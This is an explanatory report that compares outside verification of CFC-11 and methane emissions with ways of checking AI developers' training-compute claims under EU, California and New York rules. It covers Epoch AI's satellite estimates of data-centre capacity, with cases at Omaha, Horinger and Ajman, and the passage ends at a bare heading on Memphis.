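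Nearby stations give better estimates of emissions from eastern China, since the excess close to the source is 10 to 100 times larger than over the open ocean. The distant measurements are more useful for suggesting that emissions probably also rose further west and south. Some other evidence, including flasks collected in western Asia and satellite readings, also suggests this. But the only earlier estimate for any of that region, 1 to 3 Gg a year, covered northern and central India in a single month.

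Because Hu and colleagues chose their background so that the inversions would add up to the same emissions as NOAA's three-box model, the global total of 29 Gg does not independently confirm the rise. They found that the choice of background changed the total but not the regions' shares of it.

### From province to factory

Investigators found the foam makers without the inversion, which was published only in May 2019. UN Environment (2018) had already noted in June 2018 that inquiries by EIA and the *New York Times* pointed to eight Chinese factories as a primary source.

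Montzka's team had suggested that the gas came from eastern Asia, and the obvious large use for newly made CFC-11 was in foam. China is the world's largest producer and consumer of polyurethane foam, the kind used in insulating panels, so a list of foam makers and their suppliers was a reasonable place for the investigators to start.

EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. EIA later said these were more than 85% of the firms it had surveyed, which implies that it approached about 21. Sellers told EIA that most of the industry still used the gas because it was cheaper and made better foam. Some said they produced it themselves, and others bought it from factories whose locations they didn't disclose. One supplier, which claimed to be the largest in its region, used CFC-11 in 90% to 95% of its production.

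EIA calculated that use on this scale could explain most of the emissions Montzka's team had found. That calculation is weaker than the evidence that the firms themselves used CFC-11, because EIA did not choose companies at random and a trader who sells an illegal chemical has a reason to tell customers that everybody buys it. In November 2018 EIA published laboratory tests that confirmed CFC-11 in foam from companies it had already investigated. The tests make the companies' statements about themselves credible, but not necessarily their statements about the rest of the industry.

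The air measurements provided the missing estimate of how much gas eastern China was emitting, independently of the traders' claims. EIA pointed out that most of the foam industry operates in the region the measurements identified. Anyone who dismissed the traders as boastful or the inversion as uncertain would still have to explain why the two agreed.

### What the Chinese inspectors found

In August 2018 the Chinese environment ministry announced nationwide inspections. According to Reuters (2018), it planned to send its own inspectors and to have local authorities carry out "self-checks" on every company that made foam.

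EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* describes an embassy letter to the *Guardian* that gave early results. Officials had investigated 19 foam companies and found no CFCs at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still looking into six. They also found two businesses producing CFC-11 and CFC-12, and police were searching for the suspects. The trade association for plastics processors called on its members to boycott illegal blowing agents.

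By the following spring the government was denying that the problem was large. Hou (2019), in the *China Daily* article *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reports a statement from a centre within the ministry. Inspectors had checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. They had destroyed two production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. Between 2010 and mid-2018, officials had dealt with another 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes.

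EIA found CFC-11 at more than 85% of the firms it surveyed, while the inspectors found it at less than 1%. EIA probably chose firms it already suspected, which would explain some of the difference. Timing would explain some too, because the inspections began after months of publicity, which gave firms plenty of time to switch chemicals and clear out their stores. A manager also has more reason to be frank with a possible customer than with an inspector.

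The amounts seized are compatible with large-scale production but cannot prove it. The increase in emissions from eastern China was about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 19 tonnes a day, so the 29.9 tonnes seized would supply it for less than two days. However, inspectors seize only what is in the building when they arrive, which may be a tiny part of what passes through in a year.

The ministry's centre based its claim that large-scale use was "impossible" on figures from the foam industry's own association. These showed that companies had bought enough legal blowing agent between 2011 and 2017 to make all the foam they produced. But this is a bottom-up calculation from the records of the industry under suspicion. A company that bought CFC-11 illegally is unlikely to have recorded it, and if it also left the foam out of its output figures, the totals would still match. The calculation would also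 need to be very accurate to rule out the use of a few thousand tonnes of CFC-11 in the world's largest foam industry.

The centre made a stronger point when it said that the amount and location of the emissions were very uncertain. An error of ±3.0 Gg is large for a rise of 7.0 Gg, and the inversion did not identify a factory. But this uncertainty does not mean there was no rise. China responded by planning a monitoring network, with construction of stations possibly starting in 2021. In October 2019 it also sent the other parties a report on its monitoring and management of ozone-depleting substances. EIA wrote in 2021 that Chinese enforcement data had neither matched its own findings nor explained the scale of emissions.

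### Why emissions fell

Whatever the inspectors missed, Rigby's team extended its calculation and found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019. This was 10 ± 3 Gg a year less than in 2014–2017, and slightly below the 7.2 ± 1.5 Gg a year that the new calculation gave for 2008–2012.

Two other gases suggest that CFC-11 production began to fall before the inspections, so the inspections may not have caused the decline. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and they often make CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and both fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. The delay is consistent with factories cutting production first and foam makers then using up their stocks. The carbon tetrachloride emissions are also evidence that not all the extra CFC-11 came from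 old foam, which does not emit carbon tetrachloride.

The team concluded that production declined during 2017–2018. Some of that decline may have come before Montzka's paper appeared in May 2018, and so before any inspections it prompted. The scientists wrote only that early reporting, followed by action from the Chinese government and industry, had perhaps prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Air samples can date the decline to within about a year, but they can't show why a factory owner stopped production.

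Much of the illegal gas may still be in buildings. The same study estimated that eastern China's bank of unreleased gas was up to 112 Gg larger in 2019 than before 2013. If foam leaked this extra gas at the global average of 3.6% a year, it would release 4 Gg annually, leaving just 1 Gg of the region's emissions for all other sources. Either the addition to the bank was well below 112 Gg, or the new foam leaks more slowly than average.

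The decline in atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 slowed before the crackdown but never stopped, although Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* says that concentrations "resumed their decline" afterward. The rise in emissions is also not fully explained, despite the article's title. Hu and colleagues point out that eastern China accounts for roughly 60 ± 40% of the global rise in emissions and 60 ± 30% of the fall that followed. If the remainder was real, it rose and fell at about the same time as the Chinese emissions, which suggests some connection.

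It might have come from parts of China where the stations could not detect emissions, or from exports. Several companies told EIA they could easily ship CFC-11 abroad mixed into polyol, one of the liquids used to make the foam. Some of the gas would then escape in the importing country, and an inversion would correctly assign those emissions to, say, tropical Asia, even though the illegal factory was in China. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale.

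### From a methane plume to an operator

Tracing a methane leak is simpler because the observer can often see the plume while it is still attached to its source. An aircraft or satellite maps the excess methane, and analysts convert the map into an emission rate:

rate = mass of excess methane × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

Suppose a plume contains 500 kg of excess methane, stretches for 2 km and moves with the wind at 3 metres a second. The gas takes about 11 minutes to travel the length of the plume, so the source must be replacing 500 kg every 11 minutes, or about 2,700 kg an hour. If the wind speed is actually 2 metres a second, the correct estimate is 1,800 kg an hour. Analysts often have to take the wind speed from a weather model, so wind speed is one of the main sources of error.

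To find the facility, analysts look for the narrow, concentrated end of the plume and compare its position with aerial photographs and maps of wells, tanks and pipelines. A second pass on a day with a different wind helps, because the plume will point in a new direction from the same origin. If the instrument's pixels are only a few tens of metres across, analysts may be able to identify a particular group of tanks.

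The next step is to find the operator in regulators' records, which list who holds the permit for each well. But a single site can contain one company's wells and tanks next to another company's compressor and pipeline. Sites also change owners, so the records have to match the date of the flight. If the plume starts between two companies' equipment, someone may have to visit with a handheld camera before either company accepts that the leak is its own.

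Even then, the operator's annual report may be true, because a single sighting does not show how long the leak lasted.

### A basin total and the companies within it

Surveys such as MethaneAIR's avoid some of this difficulty by measuring all the emissions in an area, including leaks too small to show up as separate plumes. But a total for the basin is poor evidence against any one company in it. Suppose 20 companies report a total of 100,000 tonnes, including 10,000 from one company, and an aircraft survey finds 300,000, give or take 40,000. To show that this company's figure was too low, an investigator would have to show that the other 19 could not have emitted the remaining 290,000.

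Tripling every company's figure would make the totals match but would probably be wrong for most of them. Much of the methane tends to come from a small share of sites, so a few companies with broken tanks could account for most of the excess, and several others could have reported accurately.

All 20 reports could even be true. Abandoned wells leak, and firms below a certain size may not have to report. The survey would include methane from both sources, but the companies' reports would not. The discrepancy would then be a good reason to change the reporting rules, but not to fine anybody.

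The more companies operate in the basin, the harder it is to tell which one underreported. If a single company ran everything, the investigator could subtract the emissions of cattle, landfills and abandoned wells from the survey total and compare the rest with the company's report. With two companies, each could blame the other for the excess. With 20, the investigator needs measurements of individual sites or access to the companies' own records.

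## What a compute report claims and what traces training leaves

Anyone checking a methane report can start from the number of tonnes in it, but reports about AI models often contain no figure for training compute. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have special duties, but only the EU requires developers to report how much they used.

### What the laws require

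The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can handle many kinds of task) carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers allocate chips to a large run well in advance, so the notification may be due before training begins. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of the estimation method. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

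A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request, with exemptions for some open-source models. They don't have to notify anyone unless the model also carries systemic risk.

The higher threshold may not last. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

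California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the state's law, SB 53, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other details, but the report does not have to include compute.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers their names, addresses, owners and contacts but, again, not their compute. The office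 can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for a compute figure later.

In both states, a developer makes only an implicit claim about compute. By treating a model as covered or not, it implies that training took more or less than 10^26 operations. It would file the same paperwork for a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations as for one that took fifty times as many. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which models they cover.

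U.S. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and from owners of large computing clusters. The owners were to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the only one of these duties that concerned hardware rather than models.

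### How developers work out the figure

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It describes two. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of each chip. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The other method starts from the model:

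C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in its training data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is a little over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips had averaged 35%, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is at the edge of the 30% margin.

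That margin makes a report harder to contradict. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP allows for a true total anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Both methods also depend on the developer's records. If a developer publishes its model, outsiders can count the parameters, but they still have to rely on the developer's figure for the number of tokens.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than the arithmetic. The Commission wants developers to include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, from the first large training run to later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular purpose). If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps only the best ten, it should count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. But it can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model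 that the new one learns to imitate.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and another 8 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that imitates it. The smaller model is below the European threshold, although the data centre performed 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in all. The parent might need its own notification. But an outsider who measured the data centre's work perfectly would find a total more than eight times the figure reported for the smaller model, even though that figure was correct.

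### Three kinds of compute claim

"Compute" can refer to three quantities, and a developer could report one of them truthfully while misreporting another.

- The training compute of one model, in FLOP. The EU asks for this.
- The capacity of a site, in FLOP per second. This is the speed its chips could reach, whether or not they are running. The revoked American order covered it.
- A developer's yearly total, in FLOP per year, across all its sites and all its uses of them. None of these laws asks for it.

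The work a site does in a year is its capacity multiplied by its utilisation and the number of seconds in a year. A developer's yearly total is the sum of its share of the work at every site it uses, and each training run is part of one or more yearly totals. An outsider who knows only a site's capacity therefore has to find or assume its utilisation and the developer's share of its work before estimating the developer's total, and has to separate training from other work before estimating the size of a run.

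### What training leaves behind

Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so training a model always draws power and gives off heat. Training also requires a building full of equipment, and it produces a model and usually some logs. The table shows how these traces score on the four properties of a signature.

| Property | Power draw and heat | Buildings, cooling plant and chips | Model weights and training logs |
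|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanies training | Always | Always, but they are there without training too | Always for weights, and for logs if the developer keeps them |
| Reaches places outside the developer's control | Yes, through the power supply and the cooling plant | The outside of the site is visible from above, but the chips are not | Only if the developer releases them |
| Lasts | Until the chips stop | For years | As long as the developer keeps them |
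| Has few other causes | No, since answering users' questions also takes power | Few for the cooling plant of a large AI site, but the site has many possible uses | Yes, since they belong to a particular model |

Power draw is the trace most closely tied to the work, but like a methane plume, it has to be measured at the time. Observers can sometimes do this from outside, for instance with thermal cameras on drones, which help show whether a data centre is operating. After the run ends, the heat disperses and the power draw stops or passes to the next job. CFC-11 builds up in the air from year to year, but a training run leaves no such buildup. An electricity meter may keep a record of the power, but the utility and its customer hold that record.

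Buildings and cooling plant are much easier to observe, mainly because a developer can hardly hide the huge chillers that stop billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, searches satellite images for these chillers, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which a warehouse rarely has together. But the presence of this equipment doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or switched off.

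The logs and the weights (the model's parameters after training) are the best evidence of a particular run. But outsiders can't inspect them without the developer's permission, as with the waste in the locked shed.

Capacity is therefore the only one of the three quantities that outsiders can estimate from something both visible and lasting.

### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from a satellite image to an amount of computing capacity. The calculation first estimates IT power, the electrical power drawn by the computing equipment without cooling and other overheads:

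IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type and on features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant must also remove.

The next step converts power into chips:

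number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server, such as its memory, and the other computing equipment around it. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives the site's capacity, which Epoch AI reports in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, or 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most large training runs use.

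Suppose a site has 87 MW of IT power and its chips each draw 500 watts. It can run

87,000,000 ÷ (500 × 1.74) = 100,000 chips.

If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the site's capacity is 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,500 H100-equivalents.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the cooling step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

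144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This confirms the estimate of how much heat the towers can remove, but it doesn't show how much heat the computers produce. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI normally puts at 1.2 times IT power for a company like Google, so 210.5 MW of cooling would correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW for each building.

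Neither the methodology nor the site's entry explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or left room for chips that run hotter. An outsider who estimated IT power from the towers alone would get at least twice the entry's figure.

### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

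The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI first found larger errors and then tuned the model with the same reference data. Its broader estimate is that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, being within that factor means a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

Some errors come from misreading the image. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Until then, a developer can run a substantial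 site without the most useful visible trace.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources on total power. They gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of the sources were direct reports of the site's power capacity. These may well be accurate, but if they come from the companies involved, they are less useful for checking what those companies report.

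The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. Converting power to computing capacity adds another error, because an outsider usually can't see which chips are in the building. Epoch AI infers them from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then. The capacity estimate for the three operating buildings in Omaha depends heavily on this inference.

| Omaha building | Operating from | IT power | Added capacity (H100-equivalents) |
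|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |

All three buildings have the same power, but Epoch AI credits the newest with more than twice the capacity of either of the others because it assumes that Google filled it with newer chips. If Google had instead used the same mix of chips there as in building 2, the site would have about 136,000 H100-equivalents, not 199,000. Epoch AI's estimate would then be nearly 1.5 times the true figure, even if its power estimate were perfect.

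### One run in a year of computing

The comparison with CFC-11 needs an estimate of how much work a site does in a year. Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, and with about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, it performs

199,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, is about 2% of that and would occupy the whole site for a little over a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, is 0.2% and would take about 18 hours.

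The smaller share, 0.2%, is about the fraction that a year's extra emissions added to the CFC-11 already in the air. Scientists could detect that addition because it was several times larger than the error in a yearly average of their measurements. The estimate for Omaha is much less precise. A factor of 1.4 either way puts the year's work anywhere between 3.6 and 7.0 × 10^27 FLOP, a difference equal to 34 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 340 runs of 10^25.

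Even this range is too narrow, since it leaves out uncertainty about the chips, their utilisation and the number format. The European rules count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations each second as 16-bit ones. If the developers who use a site train with 16-bit numbers, they might perform only half as many operations as calculated.

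Even a large error can leave a change detectable if it affects two estimates alike, because it largely cancels when they are compared, as with the lifetime of CFC-11. An observer of data centres can use this to track construction. If the model overestimates every tower in Omaha by 20%, it will still correctly show that the site's power tripled between the first building and the third. But taking more pictures won't reveal a training run, because the towers are the same before, during and after it.

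### Which claims an estimate could contradict

A claim about a site's capacity is the easiest to test because outsiders estimate the same quantity. Suppose Google told a regulator that Omaha had only 50,000 H100-equivalents. Even if every building held the oldest mix of chips on the site, Epoch AI's power estimate would imply about 120,000, so the claim could be true only if that estimate were also too high by a factor of 2.4. If Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of them within a factor of about 1.7, an error that large would be very unlikely.

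The regulator would still have to consider innocent explanations. Part of a building might be empty, or full of ordinary servers that do no AI work, and someone would have to go inside to rule this out. But a report that was wrong by a factor of three or more would at least give the regulator reason to ask for an explanation, though it would probably miss an error of 30%.

A site's capacity sets only an upper limit on its yearly compute. If Omaha's chips ran at peak speed without a break, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A company that claimed to have done several times as much there would be exaggerating. A company that reported too little would be harder to catch, because its chips could have been idle or used by someone else. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $9 billion, and companies seldom spend that much on equipment they don't use, so a claim of almost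 no activity would be hard to believe. But this argument couldn't show whether a company had reported its full total or only half of it. The argument also requires the outsider to know about all of a developer's sites, and Epoch AI marks even Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as "speculative".

A developer's computing capacity also limits the size of a single training run, so outsiders could catch some exaggerated claims. To perform 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents. If a start-up claimed such a run, investors could reasonably ask where it owned or rented that many chips.

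But a developer that wants to avoid the duties in these laws would understate its compute, and capacity estimates are almost useless for detecting that. A large site can perform a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than a day. A small site with about 400 H100-equivalents could finish the same run in a year, and one with 4,000 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time. At Omaha's ratio of power to capacity, 4,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 5 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many data centres below 100 MW and that it is less likely to find them.

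Lower limits would make the problem harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To prevent hidden runs, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would use power consumption and other evidence to locate chips, but it would initially rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to verify what the chips are doing.

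## Who observes data centres, and how independent they are

No such treaty is in force, so the people who check data centres from outside have no right to enter them. They work from satellite and aerial images, public records and company announcements.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, runs a database that anyone can copy and reuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a single study of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells companies a model of the industry. It also runs a newsletter, where *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a tour of a campus planned for 800 MW. SatVu takes thermal images from orbit, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026)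 offers them to investors who want to know when a site starts operating.

Governments with reconnaissance satellites can presumably do all of this as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of Chinese computing capacity. Outsiders could not check such an estimate even if it exists.

| Observer | Who pays | What it publishes | How far back | Can others repeat the work? |
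|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donors, and clients who commission research | Estimates for each site, with calculations | Database since November 2025, with some older images | Largely, if they buy the images |
| Federation of American Scientists study | A fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research group | Two case studies with dated images | May 2024 to November 2025 for the Emirati site | Yes, and the images of the Emirati site are free |
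| SemiAnalysis | Subscribers and corporate customers | Articles, some of them behind a paywall | Depends on what the customer buys | Not without paying for the model |
| SatVu | Investors and other customers | Sample images | Second satellite launched in March 2026 | Only with access to the images |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments | Little, if anything | Secret | No |

### Few second opinions

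Epoch AI doesn't depend on data-centre owners for its pictures, but it could receive income from them. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* appeals for $3 million in donations and invites readers to commission projects, and Epoch AI also sells advice. A data-centre owner could become a client, much as an oil company can hire GHGSat to look for its own leaks. The main protection is that Epoch AI publishes its calculations, so a reader who distrusts one can buy a satellite image and count the fans again.

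The study published by the Federation of American Scientists is less independent of Epoch AI than it appears. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, and the Memphis case uses the database's images and labels. Other groups reuse the data directly. For example, Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the industry's growth, takes every figure from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI has mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another, all of them will repeat the error.

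NOAA and AGAGE, by contrast, measured CFC-11 with separate instruments and calibration standards. SemiAnalysis may come closest to being a second independent observer of data centres, since it has its own model, but anyone who wants to compare its estimates with another observer's site by site has to buy the model.

SatVu could supply a different kind of evidence, because a heat image can show whether equipment is running, but its claims need some discounting. It promises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal cameras, and a company that has launched two satellites cannot watch every site continuously. It gives one example, a bitcoin mine in Texas, and no error rates.

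These observers have one advantage over atmospheric chemists, who cannot go back and collect air that nobody sampled. Satellites routinely photograph most of the world's land, so an observer who discovers a data centre in 2026 can often look up what stood there in 2023. The free European images have a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and an image that detailed exists only if somebody ordered it at the time. Old thermal images are even scarcer.

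### Less than half of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% coverage across 86 sites by September 2026, and its *Data Centers* gives a later count of 99 sites.

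The percentage is Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity of the known sites divided by its estimate of the capacity of all the chips that manufacturers have sold. The interval implies that between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity is in places that the database does not include. Scientists studying CFC-11 had a somewhat similar problem, because they could measure the gas in the global air but could not trace all of it to a country. However, they had measured their global total, whereas Epoch AI infers its total from sales.

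Most of the known sites are in the United States. Epoch AI warns that its database tends to miss data centres under 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. Small sites can occupy ordinary city buildings with nothing distinctive on the roof. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

Many countries, and some American localities, do not put building or pollution permits online. Satellite images can make up for much of this where buildings already stand, but without permits it is much harder to learn what a company plans to build next or who owns a site.

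Observers usually find a site because somebody has mentioned it. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then searched the county for buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. A company that announces nothing and builds away from other data centres has a better chance of staying out of Epoch's database.

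### What the owner supplies

An estimate for a site usually mixes evidence that the owner can't alter, such as satellite images, with evidence that the owner provided. The owner can still keep equipment out of the images by putting it indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors anyway, and so are many substations in China and in hot countries.

Announcements and chip counts belong to the second kind. Epoch AI wrote in its notes in late 2025 that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2, a data centre that xAI built in Tennessee. 404 Media quotes Epoch's reasoning that the gas turbines looked connected and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had posted about the site. The images suggested that the site had power, but the number of chips seems to have come from Musk. A regulator that later compared xAI's report with that estimate would partly be checking the company against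 its own statements.

Permits are partly independent. The developer writes the application, but for officials concerned with diesel fumes rather than AI, so it has little reason to distort the figures to mislead people about its compute. That could change if regulators began using permits to check compute reports. Permits also describe plans, which may be out of date, and backup generators at the largest sites increasingly cannot supply the site's peak power. A power company's statement comes from a separate party, but that party has an interest in keeping a large customer.

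### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is a harder test for outside observers, because they have fewer local records and Huawei is subject to American export controls on chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, summarise Epoch AI's November report on the campus. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre.

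The images date construction quite well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the campus from land clearing in October 2023. On 5 March 2026 a crane still stood over Building 4, and no vapour rose from its cooling towers. By 12 May there were cars outside and coloured smears over some of the fans. Turning blades leave these smears because many satellites record different colours a moment apart. The building therefore began full operation between those dates, which are about ten weeks apart. Epoch AI left out the northern zone because it lacked the cooling that AI equipment needs.

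Power is less certain. Four buildings have dense enough cooling for AI, and together they could support up to 286 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's entry expects only 216 MW from them once the fourth opens, because it multiplies their capacity by a reported occupancy rate for server racks:

286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW.

The 76% figure covers the whole Horinger development area and does not come from any image. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than average. If every rack were in use, the estimate for the three buildings now operating would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

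Epoch AI's own entry lists company disclosures and uses a local government notice to date the completion of one building, although Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, claims that Epoch AI used no official data. Xataka also gives two figures for cross-checking power, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are only roughly the right size. If both serve the same four buildings, the generators could not supply all the computers, let alone the cooling.

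The type of chip matters more than any of this. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's chip sales that the campus uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Xataka, SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. If Huawei had somehow filled the buildings with Nvidia's chips, they could look the same from above and hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents. With full racks as well, they would hold about 267,000, or 23% of Colossus 2's total.

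The main conclusion, that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, holds even under some fairly extreme assumptions. The figure of 81,000 is much less certain. An American official could learn almost nothing from these images about whether Huawei had obtained banned chips.

Ownership can be just as unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

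### Steel at Ajman

The study from the Federation of American Scientists compares a company's announcement with satellite images. Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site at Ajman. An image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the claim was true.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, which left only 18 days to finish them and put up a steel frame. Images taken after the announcement are better evidence because they don't depend on how fast the company could build in those 18 days. They show foundation work continuing in late May and June, and what looks like the steel frame only nearing completion in August.

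The opening date slipped too. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after work began. In April 2025 it said the "initial project phase" would finish in December 2026, or 26 months after the start. The second date was much more believable, since data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the study.

The images could not show whether Khazna had misled anyone. According to the study, "steel structures" may have meant something other than the visible frame. Outsiders also can't be sure what "initial project phase" covers. The images might have exposed the claim more clearly, if it was false, had Khazna promised a particular building by a particular date. The 100 MW figure is also the company's own, and it can't be checked against images of an unfinished roof.

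### Turbines at Memphis

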